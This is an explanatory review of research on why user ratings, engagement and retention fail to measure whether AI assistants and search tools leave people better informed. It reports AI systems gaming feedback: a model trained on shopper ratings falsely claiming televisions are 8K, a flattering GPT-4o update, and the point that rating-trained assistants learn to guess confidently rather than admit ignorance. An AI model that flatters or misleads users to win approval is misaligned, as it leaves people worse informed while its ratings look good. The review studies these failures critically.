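# Why user satisfaction and engagement fail to track epistemic benefit

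## What ratings, engagement and epistemic benefit measure

An epistemic tool is a product that helps people find things out or think something through, such as a search engine or an AI assistant like ChatGPT. The companies behind these tools can seldom observe whether a person came away better informed. They can observe whether the person pressed a thumbs-up button, typed another question or came back the next day, and they adjust their products to get more of those responses. This approach relies on the assumption, usually unstated, that people approve of and return to the tools that inform them well. Testing that assumption requires distinguishing between several things people can mean by a "good answer".

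### The basic terms

A user rating is a user's judgement of an answer or an assistant, such as a thumbs-up, a satisfaction score out of five, or a choice between two answers side by side. Engagement is what users do with a product, such as the links they click, the time they spend and the messages they send. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta improved its social chatbots, used as one signal whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. Retention is whether users come back over days or months. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, counted people as retained if they were active between eight and fourteen days after their first day.

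Epistemic benefit is the improvement in a person's beliefs, understanding or reasoning from using a tool, compared with not using it. Measuring it requires a standard outside the person's own opinion. Belief accuracy is how close someone's beliefs are to the truth, judged against an independent answer. Calibration is how well confidence matches correctness. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds with 70% confidence are true. Discernment is the difference between a person's average belief in true claims and in false ones. Measuring it avoids mistaking general suspicion for improvement, since someone who grows suspicious of everything will believe fewer falsehoods without getting better at telling them from facts.

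Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant which of three televisions has 8K resolution. None of them does, but the assistant gives a friendly, well-organized reply saying that the first and third do. The shopper presses thumbs-up, asks two more questions about the third set, orders it, and comes back the following week for help with a soundbar. Her rating and engagement are high, and she counts as retained. Before she asked, she might have thought there was a 30% chance that the third set was 8K. Now she thinks there is a 95% chance, so she is worse informed than if she had never asked. An honest reply that none of the three is 8K would probably have ended the conversation early and received a lukewarm response. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a small language model trained on immediate feedback from simulated shoppers made the same false claim.

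Another weakness of engagement is that it can rise both when a product works well and when it fails. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing that gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% because people searched again after their first search failed.

### How the signals enter a product

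The simplest route is the A/B test. A company splits its users at random into two groups, gives one the existing version and the other a changed version, and compares the average behavior of the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the change. Kohavi, Tang and Xu write in the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* that large internet companies run thousands to tens of thousands of such experiments a year. Each test needs an "overall evaluation criterion", a number that the company can measure within a week or two and believes will drive its long-term goals. An A/B test is a sound way to learn which version scores higher on the criterion, but it can't show whether the criterion was the right one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company uses thumbs data, side-by-side preferences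 and usage patterns in its small-scale tests of new ChatGPT models, and a test of that kind would count the television shopper as a success.

Ranking systems apply the same signals to individual items. A search engine or video feed has more to show than fits on a screen, so a model uses past behaviour to estimate whether the user will click on each item, how long she will watch it, and whether she will press "like". The system then puts the items with the best estimates at the top.

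With AI assistants, the signals also change the model that writes the answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) outlines this training in three stages. First, the developer fine-tunes a general language model on examples of good answers. Next, the model writes several answers to the same question, and people say which they prefer. The developer uses these preference data to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started from. Companies repeat the cycle with fresh data.

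The middle stage is worth a closer look, because it is where a human judgement becomes a number. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. In the standard version, which Nie and colleagues also used, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. With a gap of one, the higher-scored answer's chance is about 73%, and with a gap of two it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones as well as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as estimating a hidden utility function from noisy comparisons. The formula has no term for truth, so a correct fact raises an answer's score only to the extent that correct facts influenced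 people's choices.

The people choosing have traditionally been paid annotators who follow written guidelines, but developers also use the reactions of ordinary users. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart emoji, which users left on roughly one message in a thousand. In training, they weighed its scores together with those of two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. OpenAI likewise combines many reward signals, including correctness. How much harm a misleading rating can do in a real product therefore depends a good deal on its weight among these signals.

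### Why a rating can miss the benefit

Users often cannot tell whether an answer is right, because people mostly ask about things they do not know. This makes them better judges of tone and clarity than of truth. In the experiments of Liang and colleagues, the assistant had the full table of product features, while the shopper had only the assistant's account of it. Many real questions are similar. Users can see an answer's length, apparent confidence and fluency, meaning how easily it is read or understood, and people tend to take fluency as a sign of truth. Users may be no better at judging how much they have learned. Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for the belief that one understands how something works, which shrinks when one tries to explain it. A user with this illusion will sincerely report that the answer taught her a lot.

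Users sometimes see that an answer is faulty and like it anyway, because accuracy is only one of the things they want. They may also want closure. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people were more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal to answer, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Users may also want respect and agreement, and researchers call an assistant's unwarranted agreement or praise sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), users gave lower marks for respect and satisfaction to an assistant instructed to put accuracy first than to the same model without those instructions. The participants were discussing opinions and drafting emails, where accuracy is hard to see, so the lower marks probably have more to do with the assistant's manner than with any dislike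 of the truth. Such ratings may accurately reflect users' satisfaction, but they don't measure how well informed users are.

Ratings can also come too early. The shopper pressed thumbs-up days before the television arrived. Liang and colleagues point out that feedback at the end of a conversation is a forecast of how things will turn out, and that the assistant's answer influences that forecast. An answer that raises false hopes therefore also raises the rating. They propose showing the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a judgement.

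The remedy depends on why ratings fail to track accuracy. If users do not know the facts, a fact-check or an expert rater can supply them. If users know the facts but prefer comfort, more information will not change their ratings, so a developer who cares about accuracy has to ask about it separately. If users rate an answer before they can find out whether it was right, the developer can collect ratings later. Waiting does not always work, though. Someone with a false belief about a television will eventually discover the mistake by using it, but someone with a false belief about a distant war may never encounter anything that corrects it, and so still cannot judge the answer's accuracy.

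Ratings become a worse measure of quality when raising them is also the goal. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This happens because effort goes into whatever raises the number, including things that don't improve the quality it is meant to measure. The law's usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the auditing of British universities.

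A rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one that matters. Optimization pressure is how strongly selection or training pushes a system to raise a given measure. A company that reads its users' complaints once a month applies little optimization pressure and can learn a lot from them. Han and colleagues ran on the order of 10,000 training steps, and under that much pressure a small bias in the ratings can become a large one in the assistant. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o and conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

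### The case for trusting users

The opposing presumption, that users are the best judges of whether they were helped, is strong, and most of the software industry works on it. Someone who asks for a quick dinner recipe or a gentler version of an email is the authority on whether she got it. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators' guidelines encode what researchers think people should want. On this view, the user's reaction measures benefit more directly than the annotator's judgement, which is a proxy.

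Ratings do identify many bad answers. OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", in the same post that explained how thumbs data had helped mislead it. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people were most satisfied with correct answers, though false answers satisfied them more than refusals did.

Return visits may be a better guide than either time spent or a verdict in the moment. After the Bing episode, Kohavi and colleagues recommended that a search engine aim for fewer queries per session and more sessions per user, because satisfied people come back. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI similarly argued that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, while daily, weekly or monthly return shows that it is useful. OpenAI sells subscriptions, so it benefits from return visits whatever brings people back, but the argument doesn't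 depend on that interest. Measuring return visits leaves time for the consequences of an answer to appear. The shopper with the wrong television, for example, may take her next question elsewhere, provided she notices the resolution and remembers where she got the idea.

One objection is that an outsider who marks down an answer the user liked is being paternalistic, because he claims to know better than she does what the conversation was for. A person who wants encouragement the night before an exam has not asked for a calibrated estimate of her chances, and contested questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be the norm, may have no independent answer to judge her by. This objection is strong when users knowingly prefer something other than accuracy, but much weaker when they cannot see the error or have yet to feel its effects. The shopper wanted an 8K television, so counting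 the answer as a failure applies her own standard, using a fact she lacked.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. In the paper's model of an online platform, the idea holds as long as users act on considered judgement, so longer sessions mean happier users, but it fails when some choices are impulsive. A guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips may hope the host won't refill it, though refilling the salad would be fine. Even a platform that aimed only to make its users happy would therefore go wrong if it looked only at what they consume. The model measures welfare by users' own reflective preferences, so one can distrust engagement on these grounds without overruling users' judgement of what they want.

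### What evidence would decide

If ratings are a sound guide to epistemic benefit, they should rise with correctness even on subjects the raters know nothing about, and people should prefer the version of an assistant that leaves them with more accurate and better calibrated beliefs. To test this directly, researchers can randomly assign people to different versions, check their beliefs before and after against independent answers, and see whether the version that does best on ratings and return visits also improves beliefs the most. The test has to be repeated after developers train on the ratings, since a relation that held before training may not hold afterward.

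Correlations in ordinary usage logs are weaker evidence than they look. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that Microsoft Office 365 users who see more error messages are less likely to cancel, because heavy users both see more errors and stay longer. A link between thumbs-up ratings and retention could arise in a similar way, if enthusiasts both give more thumbs-up and stay longer.

Addressing the charge of paternalism requires a different experiment, in which users learn what was wrong with an answer and what came of it, then rate it again. If they lower the score, the first rating was not their considered view. If they keep it, they wanted something other than accuracy and got it, which weakens the outsider's complaint.

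How well ratings track epistemic benefit also depends on which answers researchers compare. Users could rate competent answers above nonsense every time and still give higher ratings to the more flattering of two competent assistants. Developers deciding what to release are nearly always choosing between competent assistants.

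## Experiments in which people rate answers of known accuracy

To test whether ratings follow accuracy, researchers can take statements they know to be true or false, vary the presentation, and ask people to rate them. Ratings respond to accuracy if true statements score higher, and to presentation if the same statement scores higher in clearer print or a more confident tone. Psychologists ran experiments like this with trivia for decades before AI assistants existed, and newer studies use chatbot answers instead.

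The studies use different scales, so researchers often report a standardized effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). If there is no difference and scores follow a bell curve, a random score from one group is higher than a random score from the other 50% of the time. With a *d* of 0.2, a random score from the group with the higher average is higher about 56% of the time, and with a *d* of 2, about 92% of the time.

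### Ease of reading and judgments of truth

*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, 2021), a review, attributes the influence of presentation to how easy or difficult thinking feels. Schwarz argues that people judge whether a claim is true by checking some of five things: whether it fits what they already know, is coherent, comes from a credible source, is accepted by other people, and is supported by evidence. They can do this slowly, by recalling facts and thinking them through, or quickly, by noticing how easily the claim reads. The quick method often works, because a claim that contradicts something people know takes longer to read and is harder to understand. But people notice the feeling of ease more readily than its cause, so a claim can also seem true because clear print makes it easy to read.

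Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some were in blue or red, which stand out clearly, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the less legible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the more legible ones true more often than that. Color has nothing to do with geography, so legibility must have made the difference. The effect was small, with a *d* of about 0.13.

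Other kinds of ease work the same way. According to Schwarz, people are more likely to believe a claim if the speaker has a familiar accent, if the recording is clear, if the claim rhymes, or if a photograph makes it easier to picture without providing evidence for it. Ease loses its influence when people realize where it comes from. For example, readers who notice that a typeface is hard to read stop judging the text more harshly because of it. People can also learn to associate ease with falsehood. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to do this, and the participants found it harder when the ease came from repetition than from color contrast.

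Easy reading is also pleasant in itself. In one experiment that Schwarz describes, people's smiling muscles became more active when they looked at pictures the researchers had made easier to recognize. A smoothly written answer might therefore get a higher satisfaction rating from someone who never considers whether it is true.

How easy an item is to process affects people's judgments more when ease varies between items than when all items are equally easy. Smooth writing may therefore count for more when people choose between two answers side by side than when they give a thumbs-up to a single answer. But the side-by-side format also helps people judge accuracy, since a reader who sees two answers contradict each other can tell that at least one is wrong.

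### Repetition and prior knowledge

The best-studied way to make a statement easier to process is to repeat it. In a typical experiment, participants rate how interesting each statement in a list is. Later they judge the truth of a longer list that mixes those statements with new ones, and they call the repeated statements true more often, whether or not the statements are true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and it can last for months. A meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated its size at a *d* of about 0.49, nearly four times the effect of print color.

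Fazio and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repeating a false claim made people more likely to accept it, even if they knew the right answer. For example, repetition made people more likely to accept that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth, even if they knew that the Pacific is larger.

Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how this could happen. Let *K* be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant fact from memory, *F* the chance that she accepts a statement because it feels easy, and *G* the chance that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. If the feeling of ease comes first and knowledge only matters without it, the chance that she accepts a false statement is:

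F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

If she consults her knowledge first and falls back on ease only when she finds nothing, the chance is:

(1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Suppose she has a 90% chance of retrieving the fact, answers "true" on half of her guesses, and repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.3. Repetition then raises her chance of accepting the falsehood from 14.5% to 33.5% in the ease-first model, but only from 5.5% to 6.5% in the knowledge-first model. The ease-first model fit Fazio and colleagues' data better.

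*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes that conclusion. It presents a revised knowledge-first model, in which people find it harder to retrieve the fact that refutes a false statement than the fact that confirms a true one. This model fit the older data about as well as its rival. Two new experiments, with 324 participants in total, tested the models under conditions where their predictions clearly differ, for example by including statements that almost anyone would know to be false. The results favored the knowledge-first model.

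Firm knowledge therefore probably protects people better than the 2015 study suggested. But it offers little protection when someone asks an AI assistant about an unfamiliar subject. When *K* is zero, the two formulas are identical, and in both of them people are more likely to accept a claim that feels easier to process.

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, found that focusing on accuracy when first seeing a claim protects people from the illusory truth effect. Schwarz reports that warnings similarly weaken the effect if they come before people read the claims, but make no discernible difference if they come afterward.

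The wording of the question also affects ratings. In *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, Corneille and colleagues (2020) asked participants whether statements had circulated as fake news on social media. Participants said yes more often for statements they had seen before. Without the fake-news framing, they were more likely to judge repeated statements true. A product that asks "Was this accurate?" is therefore likely to get different ratings from one that asks "Did you like this?", even when the same people rate the same answer.

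### Confident speakers

People also tend to take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, asked people to judge two financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate probabilities, while the other gave more extreme ones and was overconfident. People preferred the overconfident adviser and thought he knew more. This is a problem for anyone who wants a calibrated assistant, which has to give moderate probabilities whenever the evidence is moderate.

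In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people assessed witnesses who made an error in their testimony. The error hurt a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's, and afterward the hesitant witness could seem more credible. Listeners evidently care about calibration when they can observe it, but users of an AI assistant often can't, because nobody tells them which of its confident answers were wrong.

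People do not dislike every form of uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found across eleven studies that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not mark down advisers who described the event itself as uncertain, whether by giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or by calling one outcome more likely than another. If the same is true of AI systems, an assistant could give honest probabilities without losing much approval, but it would still lose approval by saying that it does not know.

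### Correct answers, false answers and refusals

Nahar and colleagues measured how much approval an assistant loses by declining to answer. They took 36 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of test questions on everyday topics such as what happens if you swallow gum. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question correctly in two short sentences, then wrote a believable false version that changed some important information but kept the same topic, length and format. Each refusal was a single sentence stating that the AI was unable to answer. In some versions of the experiment, it also gave a reason, either that the AI had not found enough relevant information or that the information conflicted.

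In February 2026, Nahar and colleagues assigned each of 599 American adults to one of five versions of an AI assistant, which refused none, two or four of the questions, with or without giving a reason. Half of the remaining replies were correct and half were false. Each participant went through 18 of the questions in random order, and the replies appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5 and estimated how confident the AI was. They also rated the accuracy of each reply from 1 to 5, except for refusals. The table gives the average scores.

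| Version of the assistant | Satisfaction with correct answers | Satisfaction with false answers | Satisfaction with refusals | Perceived accuracy of correct answers | Perceived accuracy of false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | 3.78 | 2.97 | none shown | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
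| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four refusals, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

Satisfaction was about 0.8 points lower for false answers than for correct ones, and almost 1.8 points lower for unexplained refusals than for false answers. Giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction when refusals were rare, but when they were frequent, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

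An assistant that does not know an answer can either guess or admit that it does not know. A correct guess would score about 3.8 for satisfaction, a wrong guess about 3.0, and a refusal at most 1.9. An assistant that aimed only at these scores would therefore always guess, even when its guess was certain to be wrong. This is a calculation from averages, and the experiment did not train an assistant on the ratings, but it does show that such training would reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

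The participants' choice was more reasonable than it may seem. They rated false answers about 3.1 for accuracy on average, near the middle of the scale, so they seem to have doubted these answers without recognizing most of them as false. A doubtful answer can be more useful than none to someone who plans to check it. The participants also had not asked the questions themselves and, unlike real users, could not rephrase them after a refusal.

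Participants viewed refusals more favorably in general than when rating individual replies. At the end of the session, they tended to agree that it is more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk giving false information, with an average of 4.1 out of 5. They averaged only 3.0 on the statement that they would rather get some answer than none. Participants also rated the assistant as a whole on competence, trustworthiness, usefulness and other qualities, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the five versions. A company that only surveyed users about the product would therefore have missed the large penalty for refusing that appeared in ratings of individual replies. A model trained on preference data would learn that penalty.

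Nahar and colleagues expected that occasional refusals might make an assistant's other answers more credible, as when a careful expert declines to speculate. But participants rated the answers of the assistants that sometimes refused about as accurate as those of the one that never did, even though an assistant that withholds its weakest answers is more reliable when it does answer.

Attitudes to refusal also varied with participants' need for cognitive closure, or dislike of uncertainty and open-ended situations, which they answered questions about before the task. Those who scored high rated the assistant that never refused about 0.4 points better overall than the others. They were also somewhat worse at telling correct answers from false ones. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for participants who scored low.

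An exploratory analysis supports the idea that confidence affects approval. Participants tended to be more satisfied with replies in which they thought the AI was more confident. The average correlation was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was 0.51 among false answers alone. These correlations can't show what caused what. People may have liked replies because they sounded confident, or thought replies sounded confident because they already believed them.

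### Longer explanations and confidence labels

Unlike clear print, extra length doesn't make an answer easier to read, but it can make the answer more convincing by suggesting that there is more evidence behind it. Supporting evidence is one of the five things on Schwarz's list. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. With the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence in each answer, people's estimates became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from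 wrong ones.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem among people asked to evaluate answers from several chatbots. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written errors as credible. They also tended to confuse criteria such as correctness and relevance, so a separate accuracy score may not measure accuracy alone.

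The largest experiment on how chatbots present their answers tested labels attached to them. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults who regularly use AI a screenshot of one chatbot exchange. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was correct for some participants and wrong for others. Some screenshots had no label, and others had a confidence rating, a percentage, source icons, or a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so the labels did not indicate whether the answer was right.

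People rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy on average and wrong answers 3.63, a small difference (*d* = 0.16) even though the errors were not subtle. The wrong answer about labetalol recommended a starting dose five times the correct one, and the wrong answer in physics gave an acceleration of 8 meters per second squared instead of 2.

Among participants who saw some expression of confidence, high confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77. Correctness raised it by the same amount, even though the researchers had assigned the confidence labels effectively at random. High confidence also raised ratings of wrong answers about as much as ratings of correct ones, so it made people believe answers more without helping them tell which were correct.

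These effects are small, though people might pay more attention to a label they had learned to rely on. It is also unclear how they would interpret it. In eight interviews that Warren and colleagues held beforehand, some people read a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

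Participants in the refusal experiment told right answers from wrong ones much better than this, with a gap in ratings of about 0.8 points, compared with 0.15 in Warren and colleagues' experiment. The experiments differed in their questions and also in their procedure. Nahar and colleagues had each person rate a mixture of correct and false answers, so participants could compare them, whereas Warren and colleagues had each person rate one answer in isolation. A user who presses thumbs-up on a single reply is also rating it in isolation.

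### Ratings after the truth comes out

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the chatbot had been right and asked them to rate it again, which comes close to the test of paternalism described in the previous section. Before they were told, participants who had seen a correct answer trusted the chatbot only slightly more than those who had seen a wrong one (*d* = 0.08). Afterward the gap was much larger (*d* = 1.94), and the type of label no longer made a significant difference.

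Among participants who had seen an expression of confidence, trust in a chatbot that turned out to be wrong fell by an average of 1.4 points on the five-point scale. They withdrew much of their approval once they learned the answer was wrong, so their first ratings do not reflect a considered preference for a pleasant answer over an accurate one. Trust fell somewhat further after expressions of high confidence than after low, consistent with Tenney and colleagues' findings on witnesses. The question probably contributed to the size of the change, because it reminded participants whether the answer was right or wrong just before asking for a new rating.

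An accuracy rating is also different from a belief, since a person can give a claim a mediocre rating and still absorb it. None of these chatbot experiments recorded what participants thought about the topic beforehand or what they remembered a week later. Schwarz describes a study in which researchers told some people that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open and others that they sleep with their eyes closed. Immediately afterward, people were less likely to accept the version they hadn't heard. A week later, they were more likely to accept either version than people who had heard nothing about crocodiles. Those who had heard a version still found the topic familiar but had forgotten the details. Ratings collected immediately can't detect this kind of delayed effect.

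Participants in the experiment rated screenshots of answers but did not have to act on them. In a survey of 1,000 AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure of its medical advice, and 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy. In the experiment, participants rated the answers about labetalol as less accurate than the answers about plants or physics. But those who saw an expression of confidence were wary of right and wrong doses alike. Someone with high blood pressure and a prescription might check the dose with a pharmacist, or might be in a hurry and take the dose the chatbot recommends, and a rating of a screenshot gives little indication of which she would do.

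## Experiments that compare felt understanding with tested knowledge

Users who rate an answer highly often believe they learned something from it. Researchers can check that belief by asking people how well they understand a subject and then testing them. If people who feel they understand more also score higher, a company can treat users' sense of having learned as evidence that they did. If not, a product can get better at producing that feeling without teaching anyone more.

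### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this illusion in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also rated their understanding again on the same scale.

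Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to explain how things worked (*d* ≈ 0.49). Someone may know that a zipper's slider joins two rows of teeth and think she understands how a zipper works until she has to write down what makes the teeth lock. Ratings rose again after participants read an expert's explanation, so the exercise had not simply made them less confident in their abilities. Someone who has just read a chatbot's answer is in a similar position, because she has a good explanation fresh in her mind but has not yet tried to reproduce it.

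Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or recipes. People can check whether they know a capital by trying to recall it, but they have no such simple way to check whether an explanation is complete. They may also mistake a general grasp of a subject for a detailed one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people answer an easier question than the one the researcher asked. People who ask how a Bluetooth speaker works usually want to know how to connect a phone to it, so someone who can do that may rate her understanding of the speaker highly.

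Education does not reliably help people judge their own understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, though not everyday ones. In Gaviria and Corredor's own earlier studies, people overestimated their understanding more on topics they thought they ought to know about, but this effect did not reappear in their 2024 experiment on national history, with 255 students.

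*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three studies, with plans registered in advance, in which explaining one thing, such as a zipper, also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. This challenges the usual account, in which ratings fall because explaining something reveals gaps in one's knowledge of it. Perhaps failing at one explanation makes people doubt their knowledge in general, or teaches them that the researcher means something demanding by "understand". In either case, the size of the fall does not exactly measure how much someone overestimated their knowledge of zippers.

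A test with a correct answer avoids this difficulty. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson asked people to choose the correct arrangement of a bicycle's parts. According to NPR Illinois (2015), the wrong options included a chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer. More than a quarter of participants chose wrongly in one study, and 43% did in another. People who knew bicycles well did better but still made mistakes.

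### Political opinions and internet search

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) applied the method to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. They asked Americans to explain in detail how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. Participants then rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for their views did not have these effects. This suggests that an assistant might reduce polarization by asking people to explain how a policy would work.

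Only part of this result has held up. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports three close, preregistered replications. Participants again said that they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions were no more moderate. Evidently, learning that they know less than they thought does not always change people's opinions.

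Search engines seem to inflate people's sense of what they know. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil had some participants look up answers to questions such as how a zipper works, while others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. People who had searched gave themselves higher ratings. The difference remained when the other group read the same information without searching for it, and even when the searches turned up no useful answer.

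Fisher and colleagues think people were confusing what they know with what they can look up. Their main measure was a self-rating, though, and people might rate themselves higher because they imagine having the internet available. The researchers therefore also asked participants to choose the brain scan that best represented their own brain while answering, and those who had searched chose scans showing more activity. *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (Ward, 2021) found that answering general-knowledge questions with Google made people too optimistic about how much they would know without it. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that asking an AI may have the same effect, and that the illusion will grow as answers become easier to get.

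### Students' judgments of teaching

For decades, universities have collected both student ratings of teachers and exam scores, which lets them compare satisfaction with learning. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues showed students a short video about why calico cats are nearly always female. In one version, the lecturer stood upright and spoke fluently without notes. In the other, the same lecturer hunched over notes and read haltingly from the same script. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember much more, but on a test a few minutes later they remembered about as much as the others.

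Students can even feel that they learned more from a class in which they learned less. *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with about 150 students in introductory physics at Harvard. Half of them attended a polished lecture in which the instructor solved problems on the board. The other half received the same handouts but worked on the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups switched for the next topic. After each class, students answered a survey and took a multiple-choice test.

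Students in the active classes scored about half a standard deviation higher on the test than students in the lectures, but rated their own learning about half a standard deviation lower. They also enjoyed the classes less and were less likely to want all their physics courses taught that way. Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the effort of working on hard problems as a sign that they were learning badly, whereas a smooth lecture seemed easy to follow. A university that chose between the two methods by student survey would have chosen lectures, even though they led to lower test scores.

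Researchers disagree about whether student ratings track learning across ordinary courses. The standard evidence comes from large courses in which different instructors teach separate groups of students who all take the same final exam. Researchers check whether the groups that rate their instructors more highly also score higher on the exam. In 1981, the educational researcher Peter Cohen pooled such studies and found an average correlation of 0.43, which would mean that ratings account for about 18% of the variation in exam scores between groups (0.43 squared).

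In a 2017 meta-analysis, Uttl, White and Gonzalez disputed this result. They pointed out that many of the studies compared only a handful of groups, so large correlations could arise by chance, and that the smallest studies reported the largest correlations. After allowing for this and adding newer studies, they found no significant relationship between ratings and learning. Some defenders of student ratings reply instead that universities should never have treated them as measures of learning. Angela Linse, who has written guidance for universities on using ratings, describes them as data about students' perceptions. On this view, a low correlation with exam scores is unsurprising, and ratings still help to identify an instructor who arrives late or explains assignments badly.

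Carrell and West (2010) avoided some of these difficulties in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* by studying the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course received better evaluations, but professors with better evaluations tended to have students who did worse in later courses that built on it. Students could apparently tell who was helping them with the current exam and rated professors lower when the benefit only appeared later, which is a more specific failure than zero correlation between ratings and learning.

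An online video resembles what an AI assistant provides more than a semester with a professor does. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) showed a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy to students training as primary school teachers in Germany. One group only watched the video, while the other then spent up to 30 minutes applying the video's ideas to new cases, such as a car driving up a hill. The task group's average felt understanding fell from 3.60 to 3.30 out of 5 (*d* = 0.69), and the group scored no better on a knowledge test than the video-only group. Both groups answered about half of the questions correctly.

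The task therefore seems to have made students more realistic without teaching them more physics. The correlation between felt understanding and test scores was 0.36 in the task group and 0.21 in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance with about 90 students in each. The questionnaire also changed slightly after the task, which may explain part of the fall. In a second experiment with 175 students, tasks in which students only repeated the video's content worked about as well in the long run as more demanding ones.

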